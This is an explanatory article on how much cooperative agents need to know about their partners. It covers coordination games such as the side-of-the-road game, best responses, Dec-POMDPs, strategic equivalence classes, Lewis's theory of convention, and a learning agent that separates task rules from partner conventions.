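# The Minimal Knowledge Cooperative Agents Need About Their Partners

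## Coordination games, policies and best responses

In a coordination game, two or more agents do well if their choices fit together and badly if they don't. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. To play well, an agent has to know something about the others, but rarely everything. A driver has to know which side of the road oncoming cars keep to, but usually not where they are going. Researchers in game theory, philosophy and AI have tried to work out exactly what an agent needs to know, and a very small game is enough to introduce the ideas they use.

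Two drivers approach each other on a road with no traffic rules. Each keeps left or right without knowing what the other will do. If both keep to their own left or both to their own right, they pass each other and each receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each receives 0.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

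Each cell has only one number because both drivers always receive the same payoff. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, and an agent's partners are the other agents in the game. Neither driver gains from the other's loss, so neither has a reason to bluff. They can fail only by guessing differently.

Both solutions are in use. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* lists Japan, the UK and Indonesia as driving on the left, and South Korea, France and the US as driving on the right. Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967. Governments set these rules, but as CORE Econ points out, even without a rule, a driver surrounded by people who keep right would have good reason to do the same to avoid a crash.

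### Best responses and the one-half threshold

A policy is a complete plan for playing a game. In a game this small, a pure policy is just a choice of side. A mixed policy gives each side a probability, such as 70% for right and 30% for left.

Game theorists disagree about what those percentages mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes two readings: either the player lets a randomising device choose, or the percentages describe how unsure everyone else is about what the player will do. A driver meeting a partner for the first time faces the same odds under both readings. A partner who tosses a coin weighted 70% towards keeping right is just as hard to predict as a stranger from a country where 70% of people always keep right.

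Let *p* be the probability that the partner keeps right. A driver who keeps right gets through with probability *p*, and so expects a payoff of *p*. A driver who keeps left expects 1 − *p*. Keeping right therefore has the higher expected payoff exactly when *p* is above one half.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given partner policy. To be thorough, the driver should also check whether a mixture could beat both pure choices. Suppose the driver keeps right with probability *q*. The two cars pass if both keep right or both keep left, so the expected payoff is

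*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1).

When *p* is above one half, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so the expected payoff rises with *q* and the unique best response is *q* = 1, always keeping right. When *p* is below one half, the payoff falls as *q* rises, so the unique best response is *q* = 0, always keeping left. When *p* is exactly one half, *q* drops out of the formula and the expected payoff is one half whatever the driver does, so left, right and every mixture of them are best responses. This is why Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, define the best response to a partner as a set of policies, which may have one member or infinitely many.

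Much of the information about *p* is useless for choosing a side. The driver will crash far more often with a partner whose *p* is 0.6 than with one whose *p* is 0.95, but should keep right with both. A much smaller change, from 0.49 to 0.51, switches the best choice from left to right.

The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coordination game in which Ann and Bob receive 3 each if they both choose the first option, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If Bob chooses the first option with probability *p*, Ann expects 3*p* from choosing it too and 1 − *p* from choosing the second. She should choose the first option whenever *p* is above one quarter. If *p* is 0.4, she should therefore choose the first option, while a player in the drivers' game facing the same probability should choose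 the second.

An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. LibreTexts' *Examples*, a teaching page on game theory, lists the driving game's three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or both choose a side with equal probability. In the third, half of all meetings end in a standoff, and each driver is willing to choose at random only because the other is equally likely to choose either side. If either driver favours one side even slightly, the other's best response is to keep to that side every time.

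When two drivers both keep right, neither has a reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is an equilibrium too, so a driver who has just arrived in the country can't choose a side from the definition of equilibrium alone and needs a fact about the other driver.

### Why one action does not reveal a policy

The same two drivers now meet twice. Each driver's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from both meetings, and at the second meeting each remembers which side the other took at the first. A policy must now specify a side for the first meeting, a side for the second if the partner kept left at the first, and a side for the second if the partner kept right. With two options for each of these three choices, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure policies.

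Suppose the partner keeps right at the first meeting. Four of the eight policies begin that way. One is to always keep right, and another is to keep right once and then keep left whatever happens. These two policies look identical after the first meeting but require opposite responses at the second.

Even a complete record of both meetings doesn't identify the partner's policy. If the driver kept right the first time, the partner's next action shows only how the partner responds to a driver who kept right. It doesn't show what the partner would have done if the driver had kept left, so two policies remain possible.

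A plan covers even events that never happen because a driver who is still deciding what to do first needs to know what each option would lead to. That depends on how the partner would react to each one. An agent also loses nothing by settling its whole plan in advance, as long as it remembers its own past moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Harold Kuhn, who showed in 1953 that, under this condition, an optimal plan leads to the same choices as picking the best option at each point along the way.

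The number of possible policies grows too fast with the length of the game for anyone to identify a partner's exact policy by watching it drive. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives a general formula for this number, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of different observation sequences an agent could have when it has to act. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a two-step game has 3 such sequences and therefore the 8 policies above. Three steps give 128 policies, four give 32,768, and five give more than two billion, even though the partner only ever chooses between left and right.

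### The general model: Dec-POMDPs

Real cooperative tasks involve more than choosing a side. Conditions change, agents see different things, and an action now affects what is possible later. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, introduced in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), which first appeared in 2000. Its parts are simple enough to illustrate with two drivers on a foggy mountain road.

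- The **agents** are the two drivers.
- A **state** is everything about the situation that matters at one moment, such as where both cars are, how fast they are moving and whether there is a rockfall around the bend.
- The **actions** are what each driver can do at each step: steer left, steer right, brake.
- The **observations** are what each driver gets to see, which in fog might be a pair of headlights or nothing at all.
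- The **shared reward** is a number that the whole team receives at each step, depending on the state and on everyone's actions.
- The **horizon** is the number of steps before the game ends.

The game also specifies the probability of each observation and the probability of each next state, given the current state and every agent's action. At every step, the agents act at the same time, the state changes, the team collects its reward, and each agent receives its own new observation. A policy specifies what an agent does after every history of actions and observations it might have had. The original two-driver game is the special case with one state and one step. If every agent always sees the full state, the game is fully observed.

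Researchers still use this model for cooperative problems. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to agents with local observations and one team reward. *SACHI* (2026) also uses it, and argues that cooperation is difficult mainly because the reward depends on what everyone does, but each agent has to act on its own history alone, with no access to what its teammates have seen or intend to do.

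That mismatch makes Dec-POMDPs very hard to solve. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with two agents, no algorithm can always find the best combination of policies in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. The problem is far easier for a single agent that sees the full state, which can find its best policy in polynomial time.

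Being unpredictable helps in games like matching pennies, where one player wins by predicting the other, but a team doesn't need it. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal combination of deterministic policies. Mixed policies still matter because an agent doesn't get to pick its partner, and the partner may well be erratic.

Bernstein and colleagues consider an easier setting, in which one planner works out all the policies beforehand and gives each agent its own. An engineer might do this for two robots that have to push a box together. The robots don't need to find out anything about each other, because the planner has already fitted their policies together. A robot needs to know about its partner when the two come from different factories and nobody has planned their policies jointly.

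### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

An agent in a game may not know the payoffs, who else is playing, or which moves the others have already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these kinds of uncertainty from strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other players will do. The simplest way to study strategic uncertainty is to assume that the agent knows everything about the game except its partner's policy.

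A standard way to model an agent's knowledge in philosophy and game theory is as the set of possibilities the agent cannot rule out. The agent knows a fact if that fact holds in every possibility in the set. Lauffer and colleagues apply this to partners, so an agent's knowledge about its partner is the set of policies the partner might have, as far as the agent can tell. An agent with a large set knows little about its partner. It learns by ruling out policies, and when only one remains, it knows its partner's policy exactly.

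In the example of the drivers who meet twice, and assuming for now that the partner doesn't randomise, the driver's set contains all eight policies before the first meeting. Both then keep right, and the set shrinks to four. The driver now knows how the partner's policy begins but not what the partner will do next, since two of the four policies have the partner keep right again and the other two have the partner switch to left.

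Suppose the driver then reads in a reliable guidebook that people in this country never change sides after a successful pass. That rules out two more policies. The two that remain differ only in what the partner would have done if the driver had kept left at the first meeting. The driver doesn't know which one the partner follows and doesn't need to, because keeping right is the best response to both.

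Knowledge in this sense is a demanding standard. If the partner might be randomising, seeing it keep right once rules out only the policies that never keep right at that point. A stranger who keeps right at a hundred meetings in a row could still be someone who picks left 99% of the time and kept right by chance. Any sensible driver would treat that as practically impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly distinguishes the possibilities an agent cannot exclude from the probabilities it gives them. A driver with probabilities can always work out which side has the higher expected payoff, however long the list of policies. But that choice relies on which partners are likely, and it can be wrong against the partner the driver actually meets.

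The driver can be sure of the best response before the set shrinks to a single policy. In the one-meeting game, if the driver knows only that *p* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, infinitely many partner policies remain, but keeping right is the unique best response to every one of them. If the range is 0.4 to 0.9, the set includes partners who call for opposite choices, and the driver can only guess. In some games, an agent can know nothing about its partner and still know its best response, because every possible partner calls for the same one. Most games fall somewhere in between, and the question is how far the set has to shrink before the agent knows what to do.

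## When a fact about a partner is strategically relevant

Researchers tried to limit what agents need to know about each other long before anyone defined the minimum. Durfee (1995), in *Blissful Ignorance*, pointed out that an agent might need to know about its partners, how they see it, how they think others see them, and so on, until there is more to know than the agent has the time or memory to use. Durfee compared ways of keeping agents "selectively ignorant" so that they can coordinate in practice.

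A few years later, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) gave a formal test. Alice's decision relies on Bob's if changing Bob's plan alone can make an optimal plan of Alice's stop being optimal. Researchers still use this test, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates it almost word for word. The test only gives a yes or no answer. For the two drivers on a road without rules, the answer is yes, but neither driver can learn from it which differences between plans matter. Lauffer and colleagues give a definition that identifies those differences.

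### From a set of possible partners to a class

The definition starts from the set of policies the partner might have, as far as the agent can tell. Lauffer and colleagues call a set of partner policies strategically unambiguous if it is nonempty and all its policies have exactly the same best responses. In the drivers' game, where *p* is the probability that the partner keeps right, the policies with *p* between 0.6 and 0.9 form such a set, but those with *p* between 0.4 and 0.9 don't.

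Requiring the sets of best responses to be exactly the same is a strict condition. Suppose the partner's *p* is either 0.5 or 0.7. Keeping right is a best response in both cases, but keeping left is a best response only when *p* = 0.5. The two sets of best responses differ, so the set of possible policies is ambiguous, even though the driver can act optimally by keeping right without knowing *p*.

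A set with only one policy is always unambiguous, so an agent that knows its partner's exact policy always knows enough, and usually far more than it needs. Lauffer and colleagues say that an unambiguous set contains no irrelevant information if adding any other policy would make it ambiguous. Because a larger set means less knowledge, an agent whose set meets this condition couldn't know any less and still be sure of its best responses.

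The range from 0.6 to 0.9 fails this condition because a driver who remembered only that *p* is above one half would still have the same best response. The set of all policies with *p* above one half meets the condition, since any policy added to it would have a *p* of one half or less and therefore a different set of best responses.

In any game, we can group all the partner's policies so that two policies are in the same group exactly when they have the same set of best responses. By a theorem, these groups are exactly the strategically unambiguous sets that contain no irrelevant information.

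The members of each group share one set of best responses, so the group is unambiguous. Any policy outside the group has a different set, since otherwise it would belong to the group. Adding such a policy would therefore make the group ambiguous, which means the group contains no irrelevant information.

For the other direction, take any unambiguous set that contains no irrelevant information. Its members share one set of best responses. Adding an outside policy with the same best responses would leave the set unambiguous, but by assumption any addition makes it ambiguous. The set must therefore already include every policy with those best responses, so it is one of the groups.

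Lauffer and colleagues call the groups strategic equivalence classes. A partner policy may have many best responses, but it has only one *set* of best responses, and that set determines the one class it belongs to. The classes are also the coarsest possible division into unambiguous sets. An unambiguous set can't include policies from two classes, so any other such division only cuts the classes into smaller pieces. To know all its best responses, an agent has to know its partner's class, and nothing else about the partner helps.

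The drivers' game has infinitely many partner policies but only three classes: *p* above one half, *p* below one half, and the tie at one half. Lauffer and colleagues prove that the number of classes is always finite. A set of best responses depends only on which pure policies tie for the highest payoff, and a finite number of pure policies has only finitely many possible ties.

The number of classes can be finite but still large. In one of the paper's examples, two agents score 1 if they pick the same option from a list and 0 if they don't. Suppose the options are places to meet in a city. If a partner picks among the station, the museum and the town hall with equal probability, the agent's best responses are those three places and any mixture of them. The same holds for every other selection of places, so each selection produces its own class. Three meeting places give 7 classes and ten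 give 1,023. If the partner never randomises, ten places give only ten classes.

### A game with a detail that never matters

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game slightly larger than the drivers' game. The agent chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
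| **Agent chooses A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let *c*, *d* and *e* be the probabilities that the partner plays C, D and E, which add up to 1. Choosing A has an expected payoff of *c* + *e*, which equals 1 − *d*, and choosing B has an expected payoff of *d*. Both payoffs depend only on *d*, so it makes no difference how the partner divides the remaining probability between C and E. For example, a partner who plays C, D and E with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% behaves very differently from one who plays them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, but the expected payoffs against both are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

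The best response depends only on *d*, the weight on D, and most changes in *d* don't alter it because its values fall into just three classes. A is the unique best response when *d* is below one half, and B is when *d* is above one half. When *d* is exactly one half, A and B tie, and each of them, like any mixture of the two, has a payoff of one half.

Lauffer and colleagues draw the partner's policies as a triangle whose corners are the pure policies C, D and E. A line parallel to the side CE, halfway towards D, divides the triangle. B is the best response to policies in the small triangle between the line and D, which covers a quarter of the area, and A is the best response to policies in the other three quarters. A and B are tied on the line, which counts as a class even though it has no width.

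A similar picture can be drawn for every two-player game with finitely many options. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains that an agent's expected payoff from each pure choice changes linearly with the partner's probabilities. The partner's policies therefore divide into regions with flat boundaries, one for each choice that is ever best, and ties occur where the regions meet.

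In the two-by-three game, learning the probability of C (*c*) sometimes helps the agent, but only because it narrows down the probability of D (*d*). Once the agent knows *d*, learning *c* adds nothing. Suppose the agent doesn't know *d*. If it learns that its partner plays C 70% of the time, D can have a probability of at most 30%, so A must be the best response. If it learns that its partner plays C only 20% of the time, D could have any probability from 0 to 80%, so the agent still can't tell which response is best.

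### Partners who call for the same response but yield different payoffs

A partner with *d* = 0.1 and a partner with *d* = 0.4 belong to the same class, since A is the only best response to either. But the agent can expect 0.9 with the first and 0.6 with the second, so most people would care which one they had to work with.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore define a finer division, the valued strategic equivalence relation. Two partner policies are in the same valued class if they have the same set of best responses and those best responses earn the same payoff against both. In the two-by-three game, A earns 1 − *d* and B earns *d* when each is the best response, so the three classes become infinitely many, one for each value of *d*. The split between C and E still doesn't affect which class a policy is in.

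An agent already committed to playing the game with a given partner can ignore the payoff, but the payoff matters when the agent has another decision to make. Suppose the agent could do a different job alone for a sure payoff of 0.7. It should then join the partner with *d* = 0.1 and turn down the one with *d* = 0.4. This is consistent with the original definition, because an agent with that option is playing a larger game. Adding the solo job to the table as a third row, with 0.7 in every column, would put the two partners in different classes.

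Decisions like this are common in games with several steps, because an early action determines which situation the agent faces later. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) gives a single-agent example. One opening move gives no immediate reward but leads to a good situation, while another gives an immediate reward of 50 but leads to a poor one. The first move is better overall. The same next action is best in both situations, and by the same margin. A planner that merged the situations on that basis would treat them as equally good and choose the move that gives 50. The algorithm that Lauffer and colleagues use for longer games therefore keeps track of valued classes.

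### Relevance depends on the game and on who the partner might be

Whether a fact about a partner is relevant depends on the game's payoffs. In the two-by-three game, the split between C and E starts to matter if A yields 3 instead of 1 when the partner chooses E. If a partner then chooses D 60% of the time and C the other 40%, the expected payoff is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the agent should choose B. If the other 40% goes to E instead, A's expected payoff is 1.2 and the agent should choose A.

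Some other changes to the payoffs don't affect what the agent should do. Adding 5 to both payoffs in the column for C raises the payoffs of A and B equally, so the agent's best responses to every partner policy stay the same, and so do the strategic equivalence classes of the partner's policies. But the valued classes change, because the agent now earns more with a partner who favours C. The change also affects the partner, who shares the payoff and should now choose C whatever the agent does. Doubling every payoff in the table instead would leave both players' best responses unchanged. In the terminology of the paper *Best Response Equivalence*, the original and doubled games are best-response equivalent.

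Relevance also depends on which partners the agent considers possible. With the original payoffs, suppose that the agent will only meet partners who never choose D. These partners may choose C anywhere from never to always, but A is the best response to all of them, so how often a partner chooses C is irrelevant. Now suppose that the agent may also meet partners who choose only between C and D. How often a partner chooses C becomes relevant, even though the payoffs haven't changed. If the agent learns that its partner chooses C 70% of the time, it should still choose A. If it learns that the figure is 20%, it can't tell whether A is best, because the other 80% could be all E or all D.

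Whether two partners are equivalent depends only on their own best responses, not on which other partners are possible. Enlarging the set of partners can therefore add members to existing classes or create new classes, but it never merges or splits existing ones. However, if the agent has been telling classes apart by a convenient sign, such as how often the partner chooses C, it may misclassify new partners who don't fit the pattern.

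A new partner can make an action worth taking that was never worth taking before. In an example of von Stengel's, the partner has two options and the agent has three. One of the agent's options always pays 3, another pays 2 or 5, and the last pays 0 or 6, with the same partner choice giving the higher payoff in both cases. (The partner's payoffs are different, but the agent's best responses depend only on its own.) Against a partner who never randomises, the agent should take either the sure 3 or the option that can pay 6, and the option that pays 2 or 5 is never best. But that option is the unique best response to a partner who randomises and makes the choice with the higher payoffs with a probability between one third and two thirds. At one half, its expected payoff is 3.5, while the others have 3. An agent that had only considered partners who never randomise would have no reason to keep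 this option in mind.

The modeler has to decide which partners to include, and there are good reasons to leave some out. In their computed examples, Lauffer and colleagues assume that partners are rational to some degree, so they consider only policies that are a best response to something or part of an equilibrium. This can remove whole classes and simplify the problem, but the results may not hold for a partner who is tired, confused or badly programmed.

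In AI research, the set of partners is often whatever the researchers trained. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes an established way to prepare an agent to work with strangers. Researchers train a finite population of partner policies, then train the agent to earn the highest average payoff with partners drawn at random from that population. If no partner in the population ever chose D, the agent would have no reason during training to watch for D. It could then keep choosing A with a stranger who always chooses D, and earn 0 every time.

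### Agents that respond imperfectly

All of this assumes that the agent reliably picks a best response, but people often don't, and neither do many machines. Lauffer and colleagues note that their definitions work for any rule that assigns responses to partner policies, and they mention two rules for imperfect agents, but they leave the consequences to future work. The two-by-three game is small enough to work out some of those consequences.

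One of these rules, the Boltzmann or logit response, has the agent choose better actions more often but not always. *EvoQRE* (2026) uses it to model the behaviour of road users in traffic simulations. Each action has a probability proportional to exp(*λ* × its expected payoff), where *λ* measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. In the two-by-three game, A pays 1 − *d* and B pays *d*, so A is ahead by 1 − 2*d*, and the agent chooses A with probability

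1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(1 − 2*d*))).

With *λ* = 5, the agent chooses A about 98% of the time when its partner has *d* = 0.1, but only about 73% of the time when *d* = 0.4. A perfect agent would treat the two partners identically, but this imperfect one responds differently to every value of *d*, so there are infinitely many classes, one for each value.

The classes get finer because a best response depends only on which action has the highest expected payoff, while a logit response also depends on the size of the payoff differences between actions. Those differences seem to matter for predicting what people do. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024) reports that the economists McKelvey and Palfrey found the logit rule consistently better than standard equilibrium theory at predicting human players' choices in data from various experiments.

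As *λ* grows, the agent's mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the three original classes return. When *λ* is 0, the agent ignores payoffs and chooses A and B with equal probability whatever its partner does, so all partners fall into a single class. The agent then needs to know nothing about its partner, but only in the sense that knowing more would not change its behaviour. With imperfect agents, the classes describe which differences between partners affect the agent's behaviour, but no longer what the agent would need to know to do well.

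The other rule that Lauffer and colleagues mention is the *ε*-best response, which allows any policy whose expected payoff is within a small amount *ε* of the best. Suppose the agent accepts a loss of up to 0.1 and considers only the pure choices A and B. Both are then acceptable whenever *d* lies between 0.45 and 0.55. There are still three classes, but the tie now covers a range of *d* instead of a single value. If the agent also considers mixtures, the number of classes becomes infinite again, because the largest acceptable share of B varies with *d*. It is 12.5% when *d* is 0.1 and 50% when *d* is 0.4.

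The exact definition ignores how much payoff a mistake would lose, and the band corrects for this. Partners with *d* = 0.49 and *d* = 0.51 belong to different classes, just as partners with *d* = 0 and *d* = 1 do. But an agent that confuses *d* = 0 with *d* = 1 loses the full payoff of 1, while one that confuses 0.49 with 0.51 loses only 0.02. An agent would have to watch thousands of rounds of play to tell 0.49 from 0.51.

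## Why the side of the road matters and a driver's acceleration usually does not

Whether a driver's acceleration matters depends on the game. Lauffer and colleagues use driving to motivate their theory because most people already have a feel for it. In their example, a driver called Alice relies on others to keep right, stop at red lights and take turns at stop signs. She drives safely without knowing where they are going, how they work the pedals or whether their cars are manual or automatic. The rules she relies on are conventions, which philosophers analysed long before anyone defined a strategic equivalence class.

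### What makes something a convention

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that when a problem has several equally good solutions, people can't choose between them by comparing payoffs, so something else has to single one out. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. The station is no better for meeting than hundreds of other places, but it stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that.

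The philosopher David Lewis took up this idea in *Convention* (1969) and applied it to problems that keep coming back. What stands out is then usually what people did last time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) puts it, Lewis sees a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, which lasts because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. Lewis's definition has five conditions. For keeping right in France, they are:

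1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. French drivers all want to get past each other, and nobody gains from a crash.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone keep right, as long as at least all but one do. If a single driver still keeps left, the others want that driver to switch, and so does the driver.
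5. There is an incompatible alternative, here keeping left, which everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one already did.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His final definition also allows occasional exceptions, such as a tired tourist driving on the wrong side.

The second condition is the useful one for a driver, because anyone who correctly expects the French to keep right knows how to respond to millions of partners without learning anything about them individually. The driver has to learn this fact because, by the fifth condition, the other side would have worked just as well.

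But drivers don't need to know that the fifth condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Tyler Burge, who imagines an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. Burge argues that their language is still a convention. Similarly, an islander who has never heard of keeping right can drive well at home. Lewis's definition therefore requires more knowledge than good driving does.

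In a common-payoff game, the third condition always holds, and the fourth only requires that conforming be the unique best response to partners who conform, because whatever is better for one agent is better for all of them. Robert Sugden and several other philosophers make a well-known objection to Lewis, that some conventions don't solve coordination problems. Sugden describes a custom for settling who gets a valuable item, in which whoever already holds it fights for it and the other person gives way. Such a custom could last, but it fails the fourth condition because each person would prefer the others to give way every time. The objection doesn't apply to common-payoff games, because agents who share one payoff can't prefer an outcome that is worse for the others.

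### Conventions, task rules and habits

A driver should brake before a rockfall no matter who is coming the other way. This is a rule of the task rather than a convention, so a driver can follow it without knowing anything about their partner. Traffic laws, however, often enforce conventions. French law requires drivers to keep right, but a driver who did so in Japan could cause a crash.

Partners also have personal habits. One driver pulls away hard from every junction and another creeps forward. If the best response to both is the same, the difference is a habit that other drivers don't need to know about. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, differ between places, and a driver has to adjust to them.

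Whether acceleration is merely a habit depends on what else is in the game, as a larger version of the drivers' game shows. Suppose a partner's policy now fixes three things:

- a side, left or right
- a style of acceleration, brisk or gentle
- one of ten destinations.

That makes 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 pure policies. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits equally likely possibilities in half, so identifying one policy out of 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

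The original payoffs depend only on the side of the road. Twenty of the policies call for keeping left and twenty for keeping right, so there are two classes and the driver needs 1 bit. The other 4.3 bits describe how the partner accelerates and where the partner is going, and neither changes what the driver should do.

Now suppose the two drivers also meet at a one-lane bridge, where each either goes or waits. They earn 1 more if exactly one of them goes. If both go, they meet in the middle, and if both wait, nobody crosses. Brisk partners go and gentle ones wait, so the driver should wait for a brisk partner and go ahead of a gentle one. Each of the two classes splits in half, which leaves four classes of ten policies. Acceleration is now as relevant as the side of the road. If half of all partners are brisk, a driver who knows only the partner's side can expect 1.5, while one who also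 knows whether the partner is brisk or gentle gets the full 2.

London drivers play this coordination game every day. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes one-lane streets where drivers going in opposite directions have to coordinate "in an unspoken language" to get through.

The partner's destination becomes relevant if the driver also has to turn across the partner's lane. Suppose three of the ten destinations lie down a side road, which the partner would take before reaching the driver, and the other seven lie straight ahead. The pair earn another 1 if the driver turns at once when the partner will turn off, or waits when the partner will go straight on. There are now eight classes, four with three policies each and four with seven. The driver still needs to know only whether the partner will turn off, not the exact destination,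 and an indicator light can show that.

| What affects the payoff | Classes | Bits the driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 | 1 |
| Side and bridge | 4 | 2 |
| Side, bridge and turn | 8 | about 2.9 |

The turn adds slightly less than one bit because the driver could already make a fair guess. If all 40 policies are equally likely, seven in ten partners go straight on. The figures in the table assume that partners never randomise. If partners can randomise, the driver can be indifferent about the side, the bridge or the turn, and the numbers of classes rise to 3, 9 and 27.

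A road sign can make acceleration irrelevant again. Suppose a sign at the bridge gives priority to eastbound traffic and everyone obeys it. A brisk westbound driver now waits and a gentle eastbound one goes, so the driver can work out the right action from the sign. Without the turn, partners fall into only two classes, one for each side of the road. The payoffs are the same as before, but the possible partners no longer include any who let their temperament decide whether they go or wait.

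Traffic lights work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf count such arrangements as a more general kind of convention, called a correlated equilibrium, in which people base their actions on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. At the bridge, two drivers who each toss a coin get across only half the time, but they always get across when a signal picks one of them.

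A driver's acceleration usually doesn't matter, partly because conventions already settle who goes first and partly because drivers leave room. A gap long enough for a car ahead that brakes hard is also long enough for one that brakes gently, though leaving it makes the journey slightly longer. Acceleration matters where the gap is tight and nothing else determines the order, as at the bridge without a sign.

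### Are equivalence classes the same as conventions?

Lauffer and colleagues write that their equivalence relation naturally divides policies into the different conventions that agents could follow. This is exactly right for the game in which only the side of the road matters and partners don't randomise, because it has two classes and two conventions. In general, conventions that call for different best responses are always in different classes, but many classes don't correspond to any convention.

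In the original drivers' game, partners who toss a coin between left and right form a class for which the agent's two choices tie. But coin-tossing fails Lewis's fourth condition, because a driver who meets a coin-tosser has no reason to toss a coin too. The game of choosing among ten meeting places has many more ties. Only ten of its 1,023 classes contain a policy of always going to one particular place, and partners in the other 1,013 leave the agent indifferent between two or more places.

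The mismatch is worse at the bridge without a sign, because none of the four classes could be a practice that everyone shares. If everyone were brisk, all drivers would go and block each other, and if everyone were gentle, all would wait. The convention that works, eastbound first, puts eastbound partners in one class and westbound partners in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a different kind of example, the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each receives 2. A hunter who chooses hare always receives 1, and one who hunts stag alone receives nothing. The best response is to do whatever the other hunter does, so partners who don't randomise fall into two classes. But hunting hare isn't a convention on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter doesn't care what the other one hunts. That leaves hunting stag without the alternative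 that Lewis's fifth condition requires, so the game has two classes but no conventions. Seumas Miller takes this as a reason to reject the fifth condition, since hunting stag together does look like a convention. Even if Miller is right, no convention corresponds to the class of hare hunters.

Some customs make no difference to the classes. In many places, drivers raise a hand to thank someone who has waited for them. The gesture is visible, widely shared and arbitrary, but if the payoff depends only on getting across the bridge, partners who wave belong to the same class as partners who don't. Wayne Davis makes a similar point about fashion, which is full of conventions even though people usually don't care how others dress.

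Some conventions are a poor guide to what people do. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still sends them. A host who expected a note because of the convention would usually be disappointed.

A class groups policies that one partner might have, while a convention is a pattern in a population. The link between them is probably best understood as inference, since an agent that knows the local convention can often infer a stranger's class from it. An agent can also find out a partner's class in other ways, and at a bridge without a sign it can't infer the class from a convention.

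### Building the distinction into an agent

In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), Shih, Sawhney and colleagues tried to build an agent that learns rules and conventions separately, because if an agent mixes up the two, adapting to a new partner can be as hard as learning a whole new task. They call behaviour rule-dependent if the task would lead to it with any partner, and convention-dependent if it is one of several solutions that partners happen to settle on.

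The agent is a neural network with one task module, which it uses with every partner, and a separate partner module for each partner. Each module assigns a probability to every action. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An extra term in the training objective pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the training partners.

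Suppose such an agent learned to drive with partners, half of whom keep left and half right. Its task module would give braking before a rockfall a probability close to 1, because braking is correct with every partner, and would give each side of the road a probability of 0.5. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module, so it already brakes for rockfalls and only has to learn which side to keep to. Once the partner module gives keeping right a probability of 0.9, multiplying the two modules' probabilities gives 0.45 for right and 0.05 for left, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

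Shih and colleagues prove that you can tell from the average best response what share of partners each response is best for, provided that the agent has exactly one response to each action of its partner. Under that condition, if the average is 70% right, keeping right is the best response to 70% of partners. Without it, an average of 50% could mean that keeping right is best with half the partners and keeping left with the other half, or that the agent tosses a coin with all of them.

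In principle, the partner module also leaves out irrelevant habits, because it represents how the agent responds to a partner, not how the partner behaves. Two partners who call for the same response can have identical modules. However, the method is based on a model in which a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about their choices in others. That assumption fits driving badly, because someone who keeps right on one street will almost certainly keep right on the next.

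The researchers tested the agent on three tasks. In the first, two players see one of four situations, each picks one of eight options, and they score only if they pick the same good one. Some situations have one good option, so the rules determine the choice, and others have two, so the players need a convention. In the second task, the players take turns placing a red and a blue block. Only the player with the red block sees the target pattern, so that player's moves have to show the partner where the blue block goes. The third is a cut-down version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with one colour and five ranks.

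The agent generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives, including one with the same modules but no push towards the average. In the first two tasks, it also coordinated better than that alternative when the researchers changed the task but kept the partners.

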